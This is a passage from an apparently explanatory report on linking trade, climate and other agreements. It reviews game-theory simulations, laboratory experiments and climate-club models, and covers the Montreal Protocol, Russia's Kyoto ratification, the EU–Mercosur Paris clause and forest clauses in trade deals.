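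All players start with the strategy of always defecting. Occasionally, one tries a random new strategy or considers copying another player, and is more likely to copy a player who earns more. Averaged over 1,000 simulations, linkage raised cooperation from 37.5 to 64.4 per cent in the low-benefit game and from 74.1 to 87.2 per cent in the high-benefit game.

Linkage helped in these simulations because it increased the number of strategies that enforce cooperation, which made it easier for players to find one by chance. The pooled constraint can't explain this result, because the players care as much about the future as about the present and so could sustain cooperation in both games without linkage.

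A partner who defects in one game saves the cost of 1, so a response deters defection if it takes away benefits worth at least 1 on average. A player who responds only in the low-benefit game, where each act of cooperation is worth 3, has to cooperate a third less often there. A player who responds only in the high-benefit game, where each act is worth 5, has to cooperate a fifth less often. A player who responds in both has to cooperate only an eighth less often in each, since 3/8 + 5/8 = 1. Linkage therefore lets a player be too forgiving in one game and make up for it in the other, whereas without it the response in each game has to be strong enough by itself.

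The successful players in the linked simulations used a strategy that Donahue and colleagues call Linked Tit-for-Tat. They cooperated fully only with a partner who had just cooperated in both games. If the partner had defected in either game, they became less likely to cooperate in each. They still cooperated some of the time, so a single defection did not end cooperation permanently.

Strategies that sustained cooperation in both games were also harder to displace with linkage. Replacing one took more than 18,000 random newcomers, compared with about 1,000 without linkage.

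When players could also respond to their own last moves, Donahue and colleagues found something like a transfer of slack between games. Many players adopted a linked strategy, cooperating in every game if both players had made the same move as each other in each game of the previous round. This strategy is an equilibrium if the total benefit of cooperation across the games is at least twice the total cost. The unlinked version requires the benefit to be at least twice the cost in every game. For example, if cooperation costs 1 in each of two games and yields benefits of 4 and 1.5, only the linked strategy is an equilibrium.

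In these simulations, everyone plays both games with everyone else. Basak and Sengupta (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks*, gave each game its own network, so two players could be neighbours in both games or only one. Players could link the games only with partners they met in both. When each player had 20 neighbours per game, overall cooperation first fell and then rose as the networks became more alike. Linking harmed cooperation unless about 70 per cent or more of all connections appeared in both networks. With partial overlap, players became less willing to return cooperation, even to partners who had cooperated in both games.

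Real networks may overlap much less than that. Basak and Sengupta compared lunch and work ties in a Danish computer science department, and marriage and business ties among the leading families of Renaissance Florence. About 30 to 34 per cent of the connections appeared in both networks. Governments linking two treaties with different members would have the same difficulty, because a threat to withdraw from one treaty won't deter a country that doesn't belong to it.

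Basak and Sengupta also produced a simple case of contagion by making players misremember their partners' moves in only one of the two games. As these errors became more frequent, cooperation in the error-free game fell from 83 to 61 per cent with linkage but stayed at about 85 per cent without it.

### What people do in the laboratory

The simulated players had thousands of chances to discover a good strategy. Laferrière and colleagues tested whether people find one in about an hour and a half. In their first experiment, 436 students in Lausanne played the easy and hard games described earlier, either with the same partner in both or with a different partner in each. A match lasted at least three rounds and then continued with a probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the group. After each match, the students got new partners.

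Theory predicted the clearest benefit at a probability of 0.5, where only students with a single partner should have been able to sustain cooperation in the hard game. But these students did not cooperate more in that game or overall, at 0.5 or at either of the other probabilities. They did not earn more either, with a difference of about 2 points per round out of roughly 180.

Then 128 new students played the version in which the hard game comes first in each round, which should have made linkage much more powerful. With one partner, cooperation in the hard game rose from 42 to 59 per cent, and was now higher than with two partners. But cooperation in the easy game was slightly lower than with two partners, so overall cooperation was 60 per cent with one partner and 57 per cent with two, a difference that is not statistically significant.

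The averages conceal a large change in the pattern of cooperation. These are the shares of rounds with each outcome at a continuation probability of 0.5, as Montez and colleagues report them in the working paper:

| Both players cooperated in | One partner, games at once | Two partners, games at once | One partner, hard game first | Two partners, hard game first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both games | 24% | 14% | 41% | 23% |
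| Easy game only | 17% | 26% | 7% | 29% |
| Hard game only | 1% | 7% | 3% | 8% |
| Neither game | 58% | 53% | 49% | 40% |

Students who had the same partner in both games succeeded in both or failed in both 82 per cent of the time when they played the games at once, compared with 67 per cent for students who had a different partner in each. When they played the hard game first, the figures were 90 and 63 per cent. Having a single partner made students more likely to cooperate in both games, but it also made an easy game more likely to fail along with a hard one.

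In *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025) included a group of students who played only one game, a comparison the Lausanne experiments lacked. They recruited 316 students at the University of Exeter. In each round, a student could pay 2 points to give a partner 4 points in the high-benefit game or 3 points in the low-benefit game. Each pairing lasted at least 20 rounds.

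| Average cooperation | One game only | Both games, one partner | Both games, two partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-benefit game | 78.6% | 60.5% | 62.4% |
| Low-benefit game | 70.3% | 54.0% | 52.2% |

Students with one partner cooperated about as much as students with two, which agrees with the Lausanne result. Both groups cooperated less than students who played a single game, although in the low-benefit game only one of the two differences was statistically significant. The gap was there from the first round, before anyone had a breach to punish, so meeting the same partner twice can't be the reason for it. Something about playing two games seems to have made the students less cooperative.

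This helps explain why earlier experiments disagree. According to Montez and colleagues, Phillips and Mason (1992) and several others found some support for the idea that multimarket contact increases cooperation. Güth and colleagues (2016) found no effect, and Yang and colleagues (2016) found a negative one. Most of these experiments did not end at random, so players may have had different ideas about how long the game would last. Yang and colleagues used a random ending, but they compared players in one game with players in two. The lower cooperation they found could come from having a second game, as it apparently did in Exeter, rather than from meeting the same partner in both.

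The least encouraging result comes from Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games*. They paired a prisoner's dilemma with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Neither hunter gains by abandoning a partner who is going for the stag, so they need confidence in each other but no threat of punishment. In theory, players could use the stag hunt to support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without making the hunt less successful. In practice, having the same partner in both games could reduce success in both and lowered payoffs.

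Simulations had already pointed to this danger. Donahue and colleagues found that linkage slightly reduced cooperation when one of the games was of this type. When Basak and Sengupta linked two such games, cooperation in the lower-benefit game fell from about 77 to 19 per cent. An agreement that works because the parties trust each other can lose more from linkage than it gains.

### Why people link their games but do not gain

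Students who played both games with the same partner responded in one game to what the partner did in the other. In Exeter, they cooperated in the high-benefit game about 90 per cent of the time when the partner had just cooperated in both games, but only 65 per cent of the time when the partner had defected in just the low-benefit game. When students played the two games with different partners, a defection in the low-benefit game made almost no difference to their cooperation in the high-benefit game (86 per cent against 84).

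But the linked punishment was much weaker than the theory assumes. In Lausanne, Montez and colleagues recorded what students did after cooperating in both games and meeting a defection in just one. At a continuation probability of 0.5, they responded like this in the next round:

| Next move | One partner | Two partners |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in both games | 25% | 15% |
| Defect in one game | 45% | 68% |
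| Cooperate in both games | 30% | 17% |

Students who played both games with one partner were more likely to punish a defection in both games than students with two partners, but they were also more likely to forgive it completely. These differences almost cancelled out. After such a breach, students defected in an average of 0.95 games with one partner and 0.98 with two, though some of the defections with two partners hit the one who had done nothing wrong. Linkage therefore made punishment less predictable without making it much larger, and a student thinking of cheating in the hard game had little reason to expect to lose cooperation in both games.

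The 2025 experiment points to the same weakness. Many subjects punished only in the game where the breach had occurred, which was not enough to deter cheating. Others occasionally punished in both games, which spread the damage but was still too rare to deter cheating.

Excessive caution is a less convincing explanation. Cooperation can be an equilibrium and still be too risky for a player who doubts the partner. A common test is whether cooperating earns more than defecting when the partner is equally likely to follow the grim trigger or always defect. Laferrière and colleagues show in their appendix that cooperation in the linked pair passes this test at any discount factor above 0.44, so it passed at 0.5. However, a student who thought the partner more likely than not to defect could still have had good reason not to cooperate.

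Inexperience may be part of the answer, but the practice the students got during the session did not help. They played about 25 matches each at 0.5, and the effect of having one partner on earnings was no better in the second half. They could also have stopped linking at any time and treated their single partner like two strangers. Montez and colleagues call the students' failure to avoid the harm a "conundrum".

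Rossetti and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in how people think about two games at once. In their simulations, having the same partner in both games normally increased cooperation. But it could reduce cooperation below the level in a single game if players often carried a move over unintentionally from one game to the other, or if they adjusted their strategy in one game without considering the effect on the other. The Exeter experiment wasn't designed to tell these explanations apart, and the low cooperation in the first round suggests that learning is not the only cause.

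### From students to governments

The students played for small sums. In Lausanne they earned about 31 Swiss francs on average, including a fee for turning up, and in Exeter the average bonus was £1.39. A government with a large trade agreement at stake would presumably think harder about its partner's response. Higher stakes might also make it more reluctant to carry out a punishment that would hurt itself too, and these experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

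The lack of communication is probably a greater difference. The students never learned who their partners were and could not tell them that a breach in one game would end cooperation in both. Each new partner had to work this out from a few rounds of play. Governments can write the link into a treaty before anyone is tempted to cheat, and Busse's operators also seem to have found a way to coordinate across markets.

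Large organisations may also find it hard to think about two games at once. A trade ministry and a fisheries ministry may each manage one agreement well and pay little attention to the other, much like the players in Rossetti and colleagues' simulations who adjusted one strategy at a time. Governments also have less information than the students, who saw every move accurately and knew all the payoffs. A government may not even know whether its partner has cheated.

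In Barrett and Dannenberg's card game, free-riders lost their gains from trade automatically, which makes it closer to a written treaty than the Lausanne experiment. Almost everyone contributed in the groups that had linked by majority vote with a commitment. The Lausanne students had to decide for themselves whether to punish each breach, and three quarters of those with a single partner did not punish in both games.

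## Can exclusion from trade or technology hold a many-country agreement together?

If one of two neighbouring countries breaks a shared fishing quota, the other can stop respecting it too, and only those two suffer. A climate treaty may have more than a hundred parties, and they can't withhold a stable climate from just one of them.

An example with ten identical countries and invented payoffs shows the difficulty. Each unit of emissions a country cuts is worth 1 a year to every country, and cutting q units costs that country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it gains. If all ten act together, each cuts 10. If one stays out, the other nine cut 9 each, because they count only the benefits to the nine of them.

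| | One country's payoff | Payoff of each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| All ten act alone | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| All ten cooperate | 50 | 50 |
| One stays out, nine cooperate | 81.5 | 41.5 |

The nine could threaten to give up their own cuts for good if the tenth cheats. If the tenth believed them, a δ of 0.5 would be enough to sustain full cooperation. But carrying out the threat would cut the annual payoff of each of the nine from 41.5 to 9.5 to punish one country. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, compares such punishments to a doomsday device.

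Without a credible threat, the treaty loses members. A country that leaves a coalition of m members gains (m − 1)(m − 3)/2 a year, so any coalition of more than three is unstable. Nordhaus also finds, in a model with this structure, that stable coalitions have two or three members, however many countries there are. If the ten countries paired off, each would cut 2 units, a fifth of the efficient amount. According to Hoel and de Zeeuw, the theoretical literature usually finds large stable coalitions only where countries gain little from cooperating.

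Under participation linkage, a country that stays out of the treaty loses some other benefit. Suppose each country also gains 5 a year from trade with each of the others, and treaty members refuse to trade with outsiders. The tenth country now gets 50 + 45 = 95 if it joins and 81.5 if it stays out, so it joins. The threat is also easier to believe, because each member loses 5 a year by refusing to trade with one outsider, compared with 32 by abandoning climate cooperation.

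Joining is harder for the first countries than for the tenth. Suppose the treaty requires every member to cut 10 units, however few members there are. Joining then costs a country 40.5 a year. If five others already belong, it gains 25 from trade with them but loses 20 from trade with the four still outside, and the net gain of 5 doesn't cover that cost. It would join only if all nine others had joined. Everyone joining and nobody joining are both equilibria, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's card game.

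### Sharing research with members only

Joint research is one benefit that members could withhold from countries that leave an agreement. *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1995) models an environmental agreement that benefits every country but that each has a reason to leave. In the model, linking it to a research agreement that is stable by itself makes both stable.

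Excluding non-members from research works only if little of the benefit spills over to them, a condition given by Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) in *International Environmental Agreements*. If research replaced trade in the ten-country example and was also worth 45 a year, members would have to withhold at least 70 per cent of that benefit from an outsider, because the outsider gains 31.5 by staying out. Carraro and Marchiori note that how much members can withhold depends on whether they can patent their discoveries, and on how long and how broadly the patents apply.

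Members may also not want everyone to join, since each member's benefit from joint research can fall once the group grows large. Carraro and Siniscalco point out that the world would then contain members, free riders and countries that would have accepted both agreements but that the members turned away. Excluding these countries forgoes the emissions cuts they would have made.

The opposite problem arises when members would rather share technology with a free rider than exclude it. The United States had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for industrialised countries. In *Back to Kyoto?*, Buchner, Carraro and colleagues (2002) examined whether the European Union, Japan and Russia could bring the United States back by cooperating with it on research only if it accepted its Kyoto target.

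The threat to expel the United States from the research agreement is credible only if the other countries would still want to carry it out after the United States has refused to join the climate treaty. Expulsion at that point would not change its emissions, at least as far as the treaty is concerned, but the others would lose its contribution to the common stock of knowledge. In this model, knowledge also lowers emissions per unit of output, so sharing it with a free rider does the climate some good.

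In the simulations, the United States always did better by cooperating on research without accepting the climate target. Europe's payoff up to 2010 was only about 0.01 per cent higher when the United States accepted both than when it cooperated on research alone, so Europe had little reason to insist on both. Buchner and colleagues concluded that the linkage did not seem an effective way to bring the United States back. They reached this conclusion even though they had ruled out international trading in emission permits. That assumption favoured the linkage, because countries that can't buy permits need new technology more.

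### A tariff on outsiders

Market access is easier to withhold from outsiders than knowledge is, because a customs office can treat each country's goods differently. In Nordhaus's climate club, every member keeps its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum, through a tax or tradable permits. The club imposes no tariffs on trade between members, but they charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from outsiders.

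A tariff based on the carbon content of each product would miss most emissions, though it might seem fairer. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so a carbon duty on its exports would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations. The uniform tariff is meant to make staying out of the agreement expensive, whatever a country exports.

Nordhaus works through the American decision when the carbon price is $25 a tonne and all other high-income countries have joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year:

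| | Cost of cutting emissions | Climate damage avoided | Effect of tariffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff, stays out | −0.3 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| No tariff, joins | −11.9 | 10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 4% tariff, stays out | −0.3 | 7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |
| 4% tariff, joins | −11.9 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 35.5 |

If members impose no tariffs on non-members, the United States is 8.2 billion better off outside the agreement, but with tariffs it is 44.1 billion better off inside. Joining spares it the other members' tariffs and, because it is a large importer, lets it profit from its own tariffs on the countries still outside.

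He then let 15 regions choose whether to join, at several carbon prices and with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. A coalition counted as stable only if no group of regions could gain by changing sides together. Without a tariff, no region joined.

| Carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if all join | Regions that join |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 18% | 9 at a 1% tariff, all 15 from about 2% |
| $50 | 36% | about 3 at a 2% tariff, 13 at 6% |
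| $100 | 72% | about 4 at a 9% tariff, never all 15 |

The club has trouble attracting members at a carbon price of $100 because the penalty for staying out does not grow with the carbon price, while the cost of joining grows much faster than the price. If the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, as in the ten-country example, four times the carbon price means sixteen times the cost. At medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than a $50 target because so few regions joined.

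All this concerns which countries join, and Nordhaus assumes that those that join keep their promises. A real club would have to detect when a member's carbon price fell below the agreed level and be willing to treat that member as an outsider.

### When outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders accept the tariffs without responding. He proposes amending trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. As discussed earlier, Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that countries would keep a promise not to retaliate. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) instead proposes a club designed to comply with existing WTO law.

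The assumption matters because much of the gain from joining comes from collecting tariffs. In the American example, tariffs collected from outsiders account for 36.7 billion of the 44.1 billion gain. If retaliation exactly cancelled the tariff gain, the United States would still be 7.4 billion better off inside. If retaliation left it with a trade loss of more than 7.4 billion, it would stay out.

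Even the first member can do well if other countries don't retaliate. Nordhaus calculates that, with a 2 per cent tariff, the United States would gain 23 billion a year from being the only member, more than the 10 billion it would lose from being the only outsider. It would therefore avoid the difficulty the first joiners had in the ten-country example. That difficulty would probably return if the rest of the world retaliated against a lone member with its own tariffs.

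Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, let outsiders retaliate. Their model covers 19 countries and regions and 18 industries, including energy. A core group commits itself first, and the others then decide whether to join. Members charge outsiders whatever trade taxes suit the members best, about 17 per cent on a typical product, counting import and export measures together. Outsiders respond with the trade taxes that suit them best. For each core group, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join:

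| Core group | Highest carbon price per tonne | Cut in world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

A carbon price set for the good of the whole world would cut emissions by 41 per cent in the same model, so the largest core achieves about two-thirds of that cut. The core matters because its main trading partners join first and then apply the penalty in their own markets too. When the EU and the United States start the club, countries that trade heavily with them, such as Canada and Turkey, join at once. China joins in a late round, and India and Australia join last, when almost all their trading partners are already members.

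In both studies, a club can work but loses its members if it demands too much. To cut emissions by about 18 per cent, Nordhaus's club needs a carbon price of $25 and a tariff of 2 per cent, while Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's needs $53 and much heavier penalties, partly because a given carbon price reduces emissions only about half as much in their model. This difference also explains most of the apparent conflict at high prices, where their club succeeds at $89 and his fails at $100, since his members would have to cut emissions by 72 per cent and theirs by 28 per cent. Nordhaus also never tried a tariff above 10 per cent.

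The club therefore survives retaliation in the one model here that includes it, but two assumptions make survival easier. First, outsiders respond one by one and keep their existing tariffs on each other, so they never form a rival bloc that trades freely among its own members. Second, the core countries cannot leave. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour check that each core country does better than it did before the club existed, but a country can meet that condition and still have a reason to leave. In the ten-country example, every member of the full treaty does far better than before, yet each would still leave if there were no threat of exclusion.

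### What the tariffs cost the members

If every country joins, nobody pays the tariffs, so they cost nothing. In Nordhaus's model, the costs are still small when a few countries stay out. At a carbon price of $50 and a tariff of 6 per cent, two regions stay out, and the tariffs waste $0.7 billion a year, compared with total gains of $228 billion.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour calculate what would happen if there were no club and every government set the carbon and trade taxes that suited it best. World consumption would be 0.5 per cent lower than now. The EU and the United States would each lose 0.3 per cent, Canada 1.6 per cent and Saudi Arabia 3.9 per cent. The trade taxes would reduce emissions by only a further 1.3 per cent. The losses should be smaller for a club with a handful of outsiders, since the calculation assumes a trade war of all against all. They still illustrate the risk of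 starting a club with heavy penalties if it then fails to grow.

Some members would bear more of the cost than others. A small country gains little from its own tariffs, because its purchases hardly affect world prices. Carraro and Siniscalco had already noted that some countries that benefit from environmental cooperation would lose by imposing the sanctions that support it. Such a country might join the club and then try to avoid charging the tariff.

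Some countries would also join only because staying out had become worse. Across the combinations of carbon price and positive tariff that Nordhaus tried, regions ended up worse off than with no club in 12 per cent of cases. South Africa and the region he calls Eurasia lost most often because their economies emit so much carbon per unit of output. They face expensive emissions cuts if they join and tariffs if they don't. This is closer to the coercive sanctions described in the first section than to a bargain that both sides want, and a government that joins on these terms has a strong reason to leave once the penalty weakens.

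Members could pay such countries to take part. *Climate clubs and carbon border adjustments* describes redistribution as necessary to keep countries in the agreement when carbon pricing would otherwise erode their gains from trade. Nordhaus would exempt very poor countries for a time but rules out payments because they give members something to fight over. Suppose three regions gain 300 from an agreement, share it equally, and decide by majority. Two of them can propose taking 110 each and leaving 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of the two a better deal, and so on without end. A single carbon price leaves less room for this kind of bargaining, but it does not help South Africa.

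### Both agreements or neither

A club could go further and require each country to accept both trade and climate cooperation or go without either. Conconi and Perroni (2001), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, studied such a rule in a model of three identical countries that trade and share one atmosphere. The model treats agreements as binding once signed, so its results concern who signs and don't cover cheating.

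The rule tends to help when the environmental stakes are small relative to trade and an outsider can benefit from the cuts others make. A country would then prefer to skip the environmental agreement and stay in the trade agreement. The rule removes that option, and the country would lose too much by giving up the trade agreement.

It can do harm when cutting emissions is expensive. This is because the rule also limits what the remaining countries can do after one has left. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that each of the three countries gets 10 if all of them cooperate on both issues. If one leaves, the other two have three possible responses:

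| Response of the other two | Payoff of each of the two | Payoff of the country that left |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate on trade and environment | 8 | 11 |
| Cooperate on trade only | 9 | 4 |
| Cooperate on neither | 5 | 5 |

If the two remaining countries are free to choose, they will keep their trade agreement and drop the costly environmental one. The country that left then gets 4, which is less than it would have got by staying. Under the both-or-neither rule, the two can't drop only the environmental agreement. They prefer the 8 they get from cooperating on both issues to the 5 they get from cooperating on neither, so they keep both agreements, and the country that left gets 11. It is therefore better off leaving, and the rule breaks up a three-country agreement that would have survived without it.

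Even a ban on trade sanctions can sometimes help, according to Conconi, because it makes partial cooperation harder to sustain. If the remaining countries can't shut a free rider out of trade, they may abandon the environmental agreement, which leaves nothing to free-ride on. The ban helps in this way only if the temptation to free-ride is large compared with the gains from trade cooperation. Deep emissions cuts are expensive, so a strict rule that countries must join both agreements or neither is most likely to backfire in treaties that require the deepest cuts.

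## What have bargains between trade and the environment achieved?

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, best known among them the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments wrote a narrow version of the climate-club threat into the treaty. Unlike a climate club's tariffs, the treaty's restrictions cover only trade connected with the chemicals it phases out.

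### The ozone treaty and its outsiders

Parties to the Protocol may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. According to Brack, a policy researcher, the parties also had to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-parties. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by submitting data showing that it met the treaty's limits. Negotiators later disagreed about whether the restrictions were mainly meant to make countries join or to stop CFC factories from moving abroad.

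Membership of the Montreal Protocol grew from 46 countries to every country in the world by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. Scott Barrett has argued that the protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members were central to this growth. As more countries joined, an outsider lost more of its suppliers and customers. Members also had a reason to enforce the restrictions, because doing so kept production from shifting to countries without limits.

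Sceptics doubt that the Montreal Protocol needed trade restrictions, because substitutes for the chemicals it controls were cheap. In 1988 the American Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Protocol's cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion, and that the benefits would come to about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. A country that gains this much by acting alone isn't in a prisoner's dilemma and doesn't need the threat of trade restrictions to make the cuts.

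Poorer countries expected to gain less and held out for money. China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for poorer members' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if those two joined. Poorer members also got more time to phase out the chemicals. Only members could draw on the fund, so the payments were also a form of participation linkage. If they mattered more than the trade restrictions, that would still be evidence for linkage, though of a different kind. Linkage would have mattered little only if countries joined mainly because the substitutes were cheap.

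Later amendments to the Protocol give a partial test of the threat of trade restrictions. A country that had not ratified an amendment counted as an outsider for the chemicals that amendment added. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023) report in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* that developing countries took nearly eight years on average to ratify the 1990 amendment, and richer countries took more than four. This suggests that most of them did not see the threat as urgent.

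Trade agreements seem to have led some countries to ratify the 1990 amendment sooner. Each extra trade agreement a country belonged to was associated with a 36 to 45 per cent higher chance of ratifying in a given year, and each clause on ozone-depleting chemicals in those agreements with a further 22 to 30 per cent. One of the two methods compares each country with itself over time, but a government that was opening up to the world could still have signed trade agreements and ratified treaties in the same years without either causing the other.

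### Keeping members to their limits

The Protocol allows the parties to suspend a member that breaks its limits, and that member would then lose financial help or trade in the chemicals. As of 2022 they had never suspended a member, according to Lundberg and colleagues. They usually respond to violations with advice and money.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol came closest to imposing a linked punishment in the case of Russia, which announced in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals, and donors tied their aid to progress on a phase-out plan. Russia stopped production at the end of 2000. Since the aid also paid for closing the factories, it is hard to say how much the export limits contributed.

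Scientists traced a rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, partly to eastern China. China faced no trade penalty, but its government stepped up inspections, and later measurements showed emissions from the region falling again.

Lundberg and colleagues also tested whether ozone clauses in trade agreements changed countries' use of ozone-depleting chemicals. Their data cover 265 agreements, from three years before each was signed to three years after. When a country signed an agreement without such a clause, its CFC use rose by about 980 tonnes (weighted by damage to the ozone layer) relative to its limit, whereas CFC use fell when the agreement had a clause.

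They call this enforcement linkage, but a threat of retaliation doesn't explain the details very well. Most countries were using less than their limits before and after they signed, so their trading partners had no breach to punish. The clauses were also no more effective when the parties could enforce them through the trade agreement's dispute procedure. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that referring to a treaty that was already binding may have been enough. Another possibility is that governments accept ozone clauses more readily when they already plan to cut their use.

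The Montreal Protocol's trade clauses also did not stop countries from switching to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Protocol did not cover HFCs until 2016. Each 1 per cent cut in the limit for the chemicals they replaced was associated with a rise of about 0.2 per cent in HFC emissions.

### Russia's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol

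The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions ratified it. After the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not reach 55 per cent without Russia, which accounted for about 17 per cent.

To join the World Trade Organization, Russia needed to settle terms with the EU. They reached a deal in May 2004, and President Putin said that the EU had met Russia halfway and that this was bound to affect Russia's position on the Kyoto Protocol. Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it took effect in February 2005.

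The two sides never wrote this exchange into an agreement, and Russia had another reason to ratify. Its Kyoto target was to keep emissions at the 1990 level. Soviet industry had since collapsed, leaving emissions about a third below that level, so Russia could expect to have spare emission permits to sell. The EU's support on trade may have persuaded Russia to ratify, or may only have affected when it did.

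This deal involved negotiation linkage but not enforcement linkage. The EU got the ratification it wanted, but neither side had made Russia's access to trade depend on its later action on emissions. Russia later announced that it would not accept a target for the treaty's second period, which began in 2013, but it still joined the WTO in August 2012.

The EU would have had trouble adding a trade penalty later. Perez, in *Multiple Regimes, Issue Linkage, and International Cooperation*, thought that using trade measures to enforce Kyoto would probably conflict with the WTO's basic principles. Kyoto's own penalty barred a country that missed its target from selling permits. Russia had permits to sell and so had something to lose, but its target was so loose that Russia was never likely to miss it, and Russia could decline any future target.

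### The Paris clause in the EU–Mercosur agreement

The EU's Partnership Agreement with Mercosur, the trade bloc of Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, opens the two sides' markets to each other and makes membership of the Paris climate agreement an "essential element" of the deal. If a country leaves the Paris Agreement, or stops taking part in good faith, the other side can suspend the trade benefits.

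Nobody has used this clause, but a threat during the negotiations may have had some effect. Jair Bolsonaro talked of taking Brazil out of the Paris Agreement while running for president in 2018. The following year, President Macron said that France would not sign a trade deal if Brazil left. Brazil stayed in, although Bolsonaro also faced pressure at home, including from farm exporters worried about their markets.

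Brazil stayed in the Paris Agreement, but this did little to protect the Amazon rainforest. The country's space research institute recorded about 7,500 square kilometres of clearing there in 2018 and about 13,000 in 2021. The agreement lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it, so a government can remain a member while deforestation gets worse.

It is also unclear what, short of leaving, would count as a breach. In Eco-Business' *Birth of biggest ever trade bloc troubles environmental experts*, the Polish economist Igor Olech objects that the deal allows action over a "serious breach" of environmental standards but does not make clear what the standards are or how to measure deforestation. Greenpeace (2025) calls the forest provisions weak. Suspending trade would also hurt European exporters, so the EU is unlikely to do it over a disputed or minor failure.

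Another part of the deal, its "rebalancing" mechanism, could work against environmental policy. It lets a country seek compensation if the other side's measures take away benefits it expected. The EU has a separate regulation meant to keep products from recently deforested land off its market, which experts interviewed for Mongabay's *As EU-Mercosur agreement goes into effect, environmentalists raise red flags* (2026) think could reduce some of the damage. *The EU-Mercosur Deal Comes With Serious Environmental and Social Implications* describes a study in which the law firm ClientEarth warns that the mechanism could neutralise this regulation. The EU would then be risking its own trade benefits by protecting forests, which is the reverse of what the Paris clause is for.

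The EU and Mercosur have provisionally applied an interim trade agreement since 1 May 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application* (2026). Until the full Partnership Agreement enters into force and replaces it, any suspension has to rest on the interim agreement's own terms. On 29 September 2026 the Court's vice-president refused Poland's request to halt the interim agreement, but the Court has yet to rule on Poland's main case. The European Parliament has also asked the Court whether the agreements are compatible with the EU treaties. Monteiro (2026), in *EU-Mercosur Trade Deal on Trial*, describes growing uncertainty about the deal's future. A government deciding today how much to spend on protecting forests can't be sure it will have these trade benefits to lose.

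### Forest clauses and forest loss

The best statistical evidence that environmental clauses have an effect comes from *The Effectiveness of Environmental Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements* (Abman, Lundberg and Ruta, 2021). They used satellite data from 2001 to 2014 to measure forest loss in countries that had joined trade agreements, some of which required members to prevent deforestation or protect biodiversity.

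Simply comparing agreements with and without these clauses is misleading, because governments tend to add them where forests are already at risk. In the full sample, agreements with the clauses were associated with 7 per cent more forest loss. Abman and colleagues therefore estimated how likely each agreement was to contain a clause, given its members' forests, location, income and other characteristics. They compared 35 agreements that had one with 10 similar agreements that did not.

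| Yearly outcome after the agreement takes effect | Change without a forest clause | Difference made by a clause |
|---|---|---|
| Forest loss | +23% | −23% |
| Farmland harvested | +6% | −6% |
| Agricultural exports | +14% | −10% |

They estimate that the clauses prevented about 7,500 square kilometres of deforestation. Most of the effect was in tropical developing countries, and it seems to have come from slower expansion of farmland rather than less logging.

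The comparison group had only ten agreements, and the method matched one of them, between South Korea and the countries of Southeast Asia, to many of the agreements with clauses. Deforestation was severe in several of those countries, which could have made the clauses look more effective than they were. The estimate barely changed when Abman and colleagues left that agreement out, and a separate analysis of individual countries gave similar results. But a government that has decided to protect its forests may accept a clause and also clear less land, and matching on observable characteristics can't rule that out. In the published version, Abman, Lundberg and Ruta (2024) call their evidence "plausibly causal" and say the clauses offset the extra forest loss "almost entirely".

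The environmental clauses probably helped, but it is less clear that they worked because countries feared losing trade. Special dispute procedures for these clauses had no detectable extra benefit. But every agreement in the sample already had a general dispute procedure, so we can't tell from the study how the clauses would have done without one. Some agreements also came with technical help or required new laws, which could protect forests without any threat of losing trade.

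The trade agreement between the United States and Peru, which has a detailed annex on illegal logging, gives a clearer example of enforcement. In December 2018 Peru put its independent forest inspectorate under the environment ministry. The American government demanded formal consultations the following January, and Peru reversed the decision in April. The United States had also been blocking timber from one Peruvian exporter since 2017 because an earlier shipment contained illegal wood. In Peru's case the promise was specific, the breach was visible and the penalty could be small, none of which is true of the Paris clause.

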